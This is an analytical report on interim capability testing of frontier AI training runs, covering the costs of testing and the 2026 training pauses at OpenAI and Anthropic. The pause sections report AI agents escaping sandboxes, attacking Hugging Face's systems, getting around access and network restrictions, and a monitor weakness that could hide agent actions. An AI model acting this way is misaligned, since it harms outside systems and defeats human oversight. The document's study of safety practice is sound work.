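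A developer can report a missed test only if it knows about it, and mistakes at Anthropic have gone unnoticed for long periods. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in the company's safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. Contractors giving feedback on the models used them without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons, because their traffic was labelled "internal use". In another case, misconfigured filters let transcripts from an experiment on deceptive behaviour into the training data for several generations of models. Anthropic had told its staff to keep such transcripts out, and had made the same mistake once before.

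These were failures of safeguards and data handling, but a testing schedule depends on similar routines. Somebody has to record when a trigger occurs, choose the right checkpoint, and confirm that the test ran as intended. A company will have no lapses to report if it doesn't track these steps or if its promises are too vague to break.

Companies that discover a lapse have little incentive to disclose it. Obsolete notes that Anthropic judges its own compliance with its policy and risks little beyond its reputation if it fails to comply. Publishing a list of failures attracts criticism for each one, which a developer may avoid by publishing nothing. Responding to the August report, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for the disclosures but called several of the mistakes embarrassing. He also allowed that worse failures might remain undisclosed.

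A developer's silence about missed tests is only weak evidence that it missed none. In a hypothetical example, five of ten developers miss a promised test, and one of those five discovers and discloses it. Four of the nine silent developers missed a test, so a developer's silence lowers the chance that it missed one from 50 percent to about 44 percent. Silence becomes strong evidence only if developers find and disclose most of their lapses.

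Readers may be unable to check a developer's claims even when its report is detailed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines part of Anthropic's February report and notes that it relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal evaluations of AI research ability. METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions for its review, but most readers have only the published text. For most developers, there is no comparable account of whether they kept to their testing schedules.

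## What do the assessments cost in compute, staff and time?

No developer appears to have published a full account of the compute, staff and time an interim capability assessment takes. System cards list the tests a company ran and the scores, but not how many people worked on them or how much compute they used. Outside testers' fees can't be used to estimate these either. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, the organisation takes no payment for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI supply access and tokens.

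Better accounting rules would reveal only part of the cost. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers file itemised, auditable reports on what they spend to develop a model. A company could leave out of its total any work done purely to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks, if it justified the exclusion in the report. Without this exclusion, a developer could reduce its regulatory burden by testing less. But the paper's definition of development excludes human labour, which may be a large part of an assessment's cost.

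It is also hard to say which tests count as part of an assessment. Developers already run coding and science benchmarks on checkpoints to check whether training is going well, and the same scores can be used to screen for dangerous capabilities. The estimates below cover only the work that assessments add, and most of their inputs are assumptions.

### Compute for running the tests

Suppose testers have 1,000 tasks, run each one 10 times, and let the model use 1 million tokens per attempt. That makes 10 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time needs about 400 billion operations per token. The whole suite then takes 4 × 10^21 operations. If the training run takes 5 × 10^26 operations, the suite adds about 0.0008 percent to the compute used. In a 100-day run, the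 training cluster performs that many operations in 69 seconds.

With a hundred times more tokens, the share rises to 0.08 percent, or just under two hours of the run. But chips usually do less useful work per second when a model is writing text than when it is training. If the tests need ten times as much chip time as the operation count suggests, the basic suite takes about 12 minutes of the cluster's time and the larger one about 19 hours.

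One million tokens per attempt is a small budget for long tasks. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens for each attempt at its 170 tasks, the highest budget it had used. Ten attempts at every task would use at most 54 billion tokens, which is still 0.0044 percent of the example run's compute. Raising the budget beyond 5 million tokens per attempt improved results only modestly, so METR had little reason to allow more than 32 million.

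Elicitation can take far more compute than the tests themselves. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for improvements that took up to 1 percent of the resources used in training. If testers used that share of the training compute to fine-tune the finished model for a dangerous skill, it would take 5 × 10^24 operations, 1,250 times as many as the basic suite. Brief fine-tuning to make a checkpoint follow instructions would take much less compute.

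To convert these amounts into money, suppose that the run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days and that each chip rents for $3 an hour. The run then costs $720 million. The $3 rate is a round figure for illustration, because rental rates depend on the type of chip and the length of the contract. Every price below scales with it.

| Work | Operations | Share of the run | Price if chips work as efficiently as in training |
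|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, 10 attempts, 1 million tokens each | 4 × 10^21 | 0.0008% | $5,800 |
| 170 tasks, 10 attempts, 32 million tokens each | 2.2 × 10^22 | 0.0044% | $31,000 |
| The first suite with 100 times more tokens | 4 × 10^23 | 0.08% | $576,000 |
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the run's compute | 5 × 10^24 | 1% | $7.2 million |

A developer that tests several checkpoints, each with and without refusals, must multiply these figures by the number of versions. Running the first suite on ten versions would cost $58,000, or $580,000 with the less efficient use of chips.

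### The rising price of frontier tests

These figures will soon be out of date. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token counts from benchmark runs with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the price of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models were larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. A developer testing its newest model always pays this rising price.

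OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. At that price, running 1,000 tasks would cost $3 million. For some models, one run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

A suite that costs $58,000 today will cost $522,000 in two years if its price triples each year, and almost $19 million if its price rises 18-fold each year. The upper figure is a poor forecast because the 3- to 18-fold range covers three different benchmarks over a short period. The software data were especially thin, at 21 price points, and the average price of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat. Gundlach and colleagues also used the lowest public prices, whereas a developer runs its own model at cost. If training budgets also triple each year, a threefold annual rise in the price of the tests leaves their share of the total unchanged.

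The increase matters more to outsiders than to AI developers. Gundlach and colleagues warn that these costs make independent and academic benchmarking too expensive for many groups. A company that can pay for a $720 million training run can afford the tests, even at several times the present price.

### Monitoring has its own bill

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of compute. The overhead varies widely between workloads. A spokesperson told The Register that the overhead reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

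Most of the compute used for monitoring goes to watching the model throughout reinforcement learning (RL), rather than to capability tests. OpenAI does monitor tests in which a capable model uses tools, but a fifth of the basic suite's compute is still a tiny amount. Suppose RL uses a sixteenth as much compute as the 5 × 10^26 operations of pretraining, and the model's own attempts at tasks account for 80 percent of that. Monitoring those attempts at the same one-fifth ratio would take 5 × 10^24 operations, 1,250 times as many as the basic suite. Pretraining would add nothing, since the model isn't yet acting on anything.

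Spending on secure test environments belongs partly to testing and partly to training, because a developer needs some of the same protection to test or train a model that is good at cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that its stricter standards for the environments where it trains and evaluates models took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays" to frontier research, but it gives no figure and does not separate testing from training.

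### Staff

Developers disclose even less about staff than about compute. About 8 percent of Anthropic's employees did security-related work in 2024, but this was to protect the models, not test them. Public information on testing staff is mostly limited to the size of particular exercises. Microsoft's AI red team used more than 70 experts to attack multiple checkpoints over several weeks, according to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, as cited by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If 70 people worked full-time for two weeks, that would be 5,600 hours. Anthropic's crop disease exercise, with five biologists and five experts in using language models, took about 160 hours before grading.

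Someone also has to read the transcripts of what the model did. The basic suite takes the cluster 69 seconds to compute, but it produces 10,000 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need 42 working weeks to read them all. Testers therefore read a sample or have another model pick out the suspicious cases. Reading 5 percent takes about 83 hours.

This reading can change the result. When METR's staff looked at failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they found seven tasks that were broken or ambiguous. Leaving these out raised METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR's staff also rescore successful attempts by hand when the model has clearly cheated. If they had counted those attempts as successes, the estimate would have been 3 hours 50 minutes. Neither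 correction affected METR's conclusion about risk, because the statistical uncertainty was larger, ranging from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

New tests also take a lot of labour. METR needs to know how long each task takes a skilled person, and it gets most of these times by having contractors do the tasks. If three contractors each complete a 10-hour task, that takes 30 hours of skilled work before any model attempts it. Fifty such tasks would take 1,500 hours, or $150,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. The cost grows as models become more capable, because testers need longer tasks to find something a model cannot do.

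METR estimated the longest time horizon its existing tasks could measure by combining the best result any model had achieved on each one. This hypothetical model had a time horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the problem tasks. To measure a model well beyond that, testers have to write and time tasks that take a person days.

An outside evaluation makes work for the developer too. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software, and updated answers to a questionnaire (METR, 2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff then had to review and approve METR's post. A developer may have several outside testers at once.

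METR lists nine evaluation reports for 2025 but only two for 2026 up to late September. It also carried out two broader risk assessments in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. The list doesn't explain the change, but METR may have had fewer people free to test individual models.

Suppose 20 employees work on one comprehensive assessment for two weeks at a full cost of $250 an hour, and 20 outside experts work 40 hours each at $200 an hour. Staff would cost $560,000. Compute for the basic suite adds roughly $58,000 if chips are ten times less efficient than in training, which brings the total to about $620,000, most of it for staff. With a hundred times more tokens, the total is about $6.3 million, nine-tenths of it for compute. In both cases the assessment costs less than 1 percent of the $720 million training run, excluding the work of building the tests.

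### How long the tests take

Published test windows are mostly for models close to release, but they are still the best available evidence of how fast experienced testers can work. miclchen collected the following examples from system cards and evaluators' reports with an AI model's help, then spot-checked them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

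| Tester | Model | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 7 days of access to an earlier checkpoint |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Most of the work in one week |
| METR | o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| METR | GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks |
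| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 days, from 13 November |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 working days |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 8 days, 2–9 April, for two checkpoints |

The list leaves out models whose testers gave no dates, so it may not be typical. The figures also mix the time testers had access to a model with the time they spent testing it. A tester who gets a model a week before its launch may work on it for only part of that week. For Claude Opus 4.5, a US government team had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of expert attacks on the model.

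Most of these windows are shorter than the experts recommend. Under the European Union's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods and serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. UK AISI had three business days to assess Claude Opus 4.6.

Testers give up parts of the work when time is short. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and a second two days later. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, and it declined to give a formal assessment. METR could not complete a fully fair comparison of scaffolds during its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Anthropic also said that its own three-month schedule crowded out better tests.

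A developer's own testers should be faster than outside ones, since they can prepare before the checkpoint exists and don't have to negotiate access. The Frontier Model Forum still estimates a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. That includes manual tests, technical analysis and expert review, which usually have to be done one after another. More chips would shorten the automated stage but not the expert review.

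### The trial that no short interval can fit

Laboratory trials with novices take the longest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one published so far. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and about half could also use language models. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, including growing human cells and assembling pieces of DNA.

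The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 paid hours in total. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay would come to about $570,000, not including staff, materials and a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms. The trial used little compute by comparison. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens, so the whole group with language models used at most 108 million, about 1 percent of the basic suite's total.

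Even this trial was too small to settle the main question. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the central sequence of tasks, and so did five of the 76 without them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with the models and 19 percent without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as this one had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

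Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, during the trial, so the results describe a mixture of models. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, about six months after the last session. A developer might analyse its own results faster, but it cannot shorten the eight-week trial by much, because cells need time to grow and novices need time to repeat failed attempts.

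In the 100-day run that goes from 0 to 16 units of effective compute, an eight-week trial of the checkpoint from day 25 would end on day 81. By then the run would have reached 13 units, more than three times the checkpoint's compute. A quarterly test schedule would leave about five weeks for recruiting participants, equipping the laboratory and analysing the data. Such trials are too slow to be the basis for deciding whether a particular run should continue, but they can show how well simpler tests predict real laboratory success.

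### Testing a copy or stopping the run

Testing a copy of the model leaves the training cluster free to continue the run. The basic suite would occupy about 57 chips for 14 days, even with the tenfold loss of efficiency. The version with a hundred times more tokens would need about 5,700 chips over the same period, equal to almost 6 percent of the training cluster.

If the developer stops the run instead, 100,000 idle chips at $3 an hour each cost $300,000 an hour, or $7.2 million a day. A 14-day stop costs about $101 million, more than 1,700 times the $58,000 cost of running the basic suite. The stop would cost $67 million at $2 per chip-hour and $134 million at $4.

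The company loses the full rent only if the cluster sits idle. It could instead use the chips for smaller experiments or to serve customers, and work worth half the rent would halve that loss. But the rent does not include the disruption to the training team or the revenue lost by releasing the model later.

Continuing to train during the tests can also cost the developer money. If the testers report on day 39 that the checkpoint from day 25 was dangerous, the developer has spent 14 days training an even more capable model. It can keep the new weights if it protects them well enough. If it has to discard them, it loses the same $101 million that stopping would have cost. But this loss is not certain, and if the chance of having to discard the weights is 5 percent, the expected loss is about $5 million. This estimate leaves out the harm that a stolen or uncontrolled model could do to others,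 which is the reason for having a safety buffer.

A buffer lets the developer keep training during at least part of the test. Under a 4x rule with a sixfold buffer, the example run can continue for 12.5 days after the test begins and has to stop only if the testers need longer.

| Length of the test | Cost of stopping throughout | Cost of stopping when the buffer runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $22 million | Nothing |
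| 14 days | $101 million | $11 million |
| 28 days (20 business days) | $202 million | $112 million |
| 56 days (an eight-week trial) | $403 million | $313 million |

The developer could avoid the $11 million for a two-week test by saving the checkpoint a day and a half earlier, at 3.76 units instead of 4, so that the result arrives before the buffer runs out. It could also hire more testers. At $500,000 each, $11 million would pay for about 22 of them for a year.

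Longer tests are much harder to fit in. A 28-day test would have to begin on day 9.5, on a checkpoint of only 1.5 units. If that checkpoint passed, the result would cover the run up to 9.1 units, so a second 28-day test would have to start before the first one ended. An eight-week trial would not fit, because it would have to begin 18 days before the training run.

### Which resource is scarcest?

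For a frontier developer, calendar time is scarcer than compute or money. The developer can buy more chips for testing, but it can give testers more time only by stopping or slowing the run. In the example, leaving the cluster idle for a day costs $7.2 million, while even the more expensive version of the comprehensive assessment costs $6.3 million.

Skilled staff are nearly as scarce, and the two shortages are connected. People spend much of a two-week assessment trying to improve the model's performance, reading transcripts and arguing about what a score means. More experts could do some of this work in parallel, but a virologist who already knows the tests is hard to find at short notice, and no one can make the final judgement until everyone's results are in.

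The order is different for small outside groups. Few can spend thousands of dollars on tokens for each benchmark run, let alone $3,000 per task, and METR's dependence on companies for tokens suggests that the expense would be significant even for a leading evaluator.

A developer can save time by doing some of the work outside the test window. Before the run begins, it can write tasks, time people doing them and check the sandbox. It can also hire the experts in advance and run novice trials on models it has already released. Elicitation and expert attacks need the checkpoint itself, so they should determine the length of the window. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers also put stronger safeguards in place before they have the results, and carry out the detailed assessment alongside a limited deployment. In a training run, this approach would mean paying for tighter security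 early so that testers get the weeks they need.

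## Has a training run ever been paused for one?

There is no public record of a developer pausing a training run solely to carry out an interim capability assessment. In the closest case, OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August 2026 while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations. Earlier that month, OpenAI had paused part of its work on Astra because of worrying test results, which is the clearest known example of a capability test interrupting a model's development.

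Press reports use the word "pause" for several different decisions. A developer may pause a run to test the model because it does not yet know what the model can do. It may pause after a test because it has found a dangerous ability or can no longer rule one out. It may also pause after an incident, in response to something the model has actually done, whether or not a capability test was due. Reports also use "pause" for a delayed start, when the run has not begun and there is no checkpoint to test.

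All the known cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all are from 2026.

| Date | What the developer stopped | Length | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | OpenAI: staff use of a long-running model | Not published | After incidents (use, not training) |
| July–August | OpenAI: RL training on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | After an incident |
| From 7 August | OpenAI: work on Astra that lacked stronger security | Not published | Because of a test's result |
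| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | At least 10 days | Mixed |
| Summer | Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, longer for some | After incidents |
| 20 September–1 October | OpenAI: RL training and tool use with its most capable models | 11 days | After an incident |
| November–January | Anthropic: its next pretraining run | At least six weeks | Delayed start |

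### Before 2026

Developers began promising in 2023 to stop training if a model became too capable for their safeguards, but none appears to have publicly acted on such a promise before 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the pause OpenAI announced that August as the company's first in development over safety concerns. Axios wrote that it could be the first time any frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model because of cyber risk (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

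Developers tested unfinished models in earlier years and sometimes strengthened safeguards in response. Starting in August 2024, OpenAI gave outside experts snapshots of its o1 models from different stages of training, and its account of their access doesn't mention a pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and a month later OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold in biology. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company responded by strengthening safeguards, testing more and adding security controls.

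A developer may also have paused without telling anyone. Engineers stop and restart large runs for technical reasons, and outsiders would not notice if one of those stops lasted a few hours longer for a test. So the public record shows only that nobody announced such a pause. Pauses for testing are probably rare, since testers can usually work on a copy of the model.

Some training runs are stopped to fix a problem, as when Anthropic restarted training of the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the dataset error. It is unclear whether Anthropic's test of the early model led to that restart or only confirmed a problem engineers had already found.

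### A pause in use

OpenAI's first known safety pause of 2026 stopped staff from using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that got around restrictions on what it could access. The company's existing evaluations had missed this behaviour, and OpenAI noticed it only by monitoring a small group of users.

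OpenAI withdrew access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time. When it replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July. It did not say how long the pause had lasted or mention any outside check.

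In this case, the model's behaviour in use led OpenAI to stop, and testing then helped it decide when to resume. Tests had the same role in several later pauses.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI immediately stopped work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then considered each type of work separately before letting it resume.

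OpenAI also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Forlini reports that other research and work on customer products continued. The company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Before the incident, monitoring had focused on frontier RL runs and internal deployments and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

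OpenAI has not published the start date of this pause or any test it had to pass before resuming, and it has not described any outside verification. In its August announcement, the company said it was slowing down because of the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The incident is the better explanation for this pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as a two-week pause after the incident to harden the company's training systems. The first worrying results for Astra came only in the days before 7 August. They could have contributed if the pause began late, but OpenAI would have had reason to stop without them.

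Chief executive Sam Altman gave a broader justification, Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. He wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if it felt capabilities were outstripping safety and alignment. He also told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". That judgement concerns the models' behaviour, so it could justify a pause even if none of them had crossed a capability threshold.

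### The Astra evaluation

On 6 August OpenAI concluded, based on expert assessments and several days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

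The next day it announced that it was pausing all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluation was running, but OpenAI reported that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. The company was moving its safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

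Further tests supported the initial judgement. On the version of ExploitBench that OpenAI had rebuilt from newly disclosed flaws, Astra also found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it found unknown weaknesses in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

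Of the known cases, this one best fits the description of a pause prompted by a test result. OpenAI was still training versions of Astra, the tests measured a dangerous ability, and the company acted within a day on a result it had not yet confirmed. If it had waited for confirmation, some of the work would have continued under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks.

Even so, the result did not stop Astra's training as a whole. OpenAI paused only the projects with inadequate security, and each could resume once it had moved to a suitable environment. The finding also came late in development. By 1 September the company was planning to release Astra soon, so the model tested in early August was probably nearly finished. If earlier checkpoints already had much of the same ability, OpenAI had been training and storing them under the old controls.

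OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. These tests could show whether the model belonged at the Critical level, but not whether OpenAI had stopped the work it said it had stopped. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release. Neither that delay nor OpenAI's later decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a training run stopped.

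### How close did the August hold come?

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. It was running smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment "before proceeding". *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI had held back several larger RL runs, all for future versions of Astra. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after the new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs.

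It is unclear whether the large run had begun before the hold. In August OpenAI called the run "planned", which suggests a delayed start. In September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused", which suggests training had already begun. OpenAI may have used one of these words loosely, or it may have completed only a small part of the run before the hold. The hold continued for ten days after OpenAI disclosed it, but the company did not say when the hold began.

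Even if the run had not begun, the hold may have interrupted a model's training. RL starts from a pretrained model, and OpenAI said these runs were for future versions of Astra. If the starting model already existed, the company was holding it between two stages of training, a natural time for an interim assessment.

The evaluations themselves are a poorer match. OpenAI described evaluating behaviour, safeguards and alignment, not dangerous abilities, alongside smaller training runs. These evaluations may have been more useful than another cyber test, because OpenAI already suspected that Astra was dangerous and needed to know whether it could train a stronger version safely. But they would not have shown how capable the stronger version was becoming.

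It is also unclear how much the results mattered. OpenAI said it restarted the run after new requirements were in place, but it did not publish a pass mark or any results that persuaded it to proceed. If the evaluations had gone badly, the company might have extended the hold or restarted on the same day with tighter monitoring.

The hold therefore had two causes. The July incident exposed weak controls in OpenAI's research environments, and the Astra results made it riskier to train a stronger model in them. OpenAI then used evaluations to help decide when to go ahead. The hold is the closest known case to a pause for an interim assessment, but calling it one would overstate what OpenAI tested and how far the run had progressed.

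### Anthropic's paused environments

In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in which its models took unauthorized actions against outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and that it briefly paused its in-house evaluations too. These pauses stopped capability tests, so Anthropic was temporarily learning less about the cyber abilities of the models it was developing.

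Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks, the tools a model may use, and the rules for scoring it. One run can use many environments, so a developer can remove the riskiest ones and continue training on the rest. Anthropic did not say how much of its training continued this way.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the company used the pause to build an automated classifier to detect dangerous behaviour, and adapted it so that training would not reward the model for evading it. By 31 August most RL had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review and others needed an updated classifier.

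Anthropic told Axios that it had paused the environments to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. METR was to carry out an independent review, but most of the training had resumed before Anthropic announced this.

On 14 August, two weeks before the disclosure, Anthropic stated that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. The pause must already have begun by then, since it lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of the month. The two statements don't contradict each other, because a company can choose to pause when its policy doesn't require it. But anyone who read only the earlier statement would have had little reason to suspect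 that Anthropic had stopped any training.

### OpenAI's September pause

In September, one of OpenAI's agents got past a network restriction during an RL run and reached the live internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives the date as 2 September, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, which quotes OpenAI's report, gives it as 20 September.

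The pause almost certainly began on 20 September, not 2 September. OpenAI resumed RL training on 1 October, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days. A pause that began on 2 September would have lasted 29 days. Someone probably dropped the zero from "20" when copying the date.

OpenAI stopped the affected run and said it would never resume training that model, even though the scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour. This is the only case here in which a developer is known to have abandoned a run.

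OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. The affected run's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, OpenAI could no longer rely on the safety case's argument for other runs with the same protection.

The scope of the wider pause is unclear. OpenAI's phrase "with tool-use (defined broadly)" may apply only to inference or to everything in the sentence. When OpenAI resumed, it mentioned RL training and internal use of its frontier models. Pretraining may have continued throughout, since it involves no tools. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, links the pause to different incidents, but OpenAI's own report attributes it to the network failure.

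OpenAI's conditions for resuming were that it confirm it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming of the system. For the red-teaming, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and reported that it had found no internet route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

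These tests came closer to a capability assessment than OpenAI's stated purpose suggests, because an escape shows both that the sandbox has a flaw and that the agents were capable enough to find it. But OpenAI was testing whether it could contain its models. The incident had already given it a reason to stop, and it had not stopped to find out whether a model had crossed a capability threshold.

There was little outside verification. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. The review found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitors.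 OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They did the review earlier in the year, so it did not assess the decision to resume.

### Anthropic's delayed start

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) cites his explanation that Anthropic had decided its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had reached. The company wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had led to the decision.

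Despite that title, Anthropic delayed the start of the run rather than pausing it. Pretraining had not begun, so Anthropic had no checkpoint from the run to test, and it cited no capability result from an earlier model either. But a delay at this point can protect against theft better than a pause halfway through, because better security that is ready before the first checkpoint exists covers every checkpoint in the run.

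Anthropic's existing models remained available. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects that included alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January, which leaves the company to decide what counts as satisfactory.

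Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led a rival by three months, the delay would use up about half of that lead. But METR had recently estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that rate, the company would make about as much progress in the six weeks after the delay as it had made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

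Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after the company went public. Investors may have been reacting to other news, but the rise gives little reason to think that a company must lose investors' confidence by announcing a delay for safety.

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining some models and already planned to spend the next weeks on their later training. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that employees would have a strong reason to expose a public claim like this if it were false. A third, RogerDearnaley, pointed to the staff transfers as another sacrifice.

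Both replies make outright deception less likely, but neither shows how long the gap between pretraining runs would otherwise have been. A schedule dated before the decision would show that. Anthropic announced the delay on the last day of the month in which pretraining was due to start, so outsiders had no earlier public date to compare it with.

### Do the pauses amount to much?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. His point about predictability fits these cases, since only the pause in work on Astra clearly followed from a capability threshold the company had published in advance. In the others, the company decided at the time how much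 to stop and what would be enough to resume.

Gizmodo was harsher, writing that OpenAI and Anthropic had mostly paid "lip service" to global guardrails while continuing their own development. Both companies say they want common rules. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit if the industry adopted a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate its pace as soon as possible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that it was important to start building tools for such coordination between companies and countries. These statements do not fully answer the criticism, because a company can sincerely want common rules and still continue development without them. The pauses are better evidence of sincerity because they delayed work the companies wanted to do.

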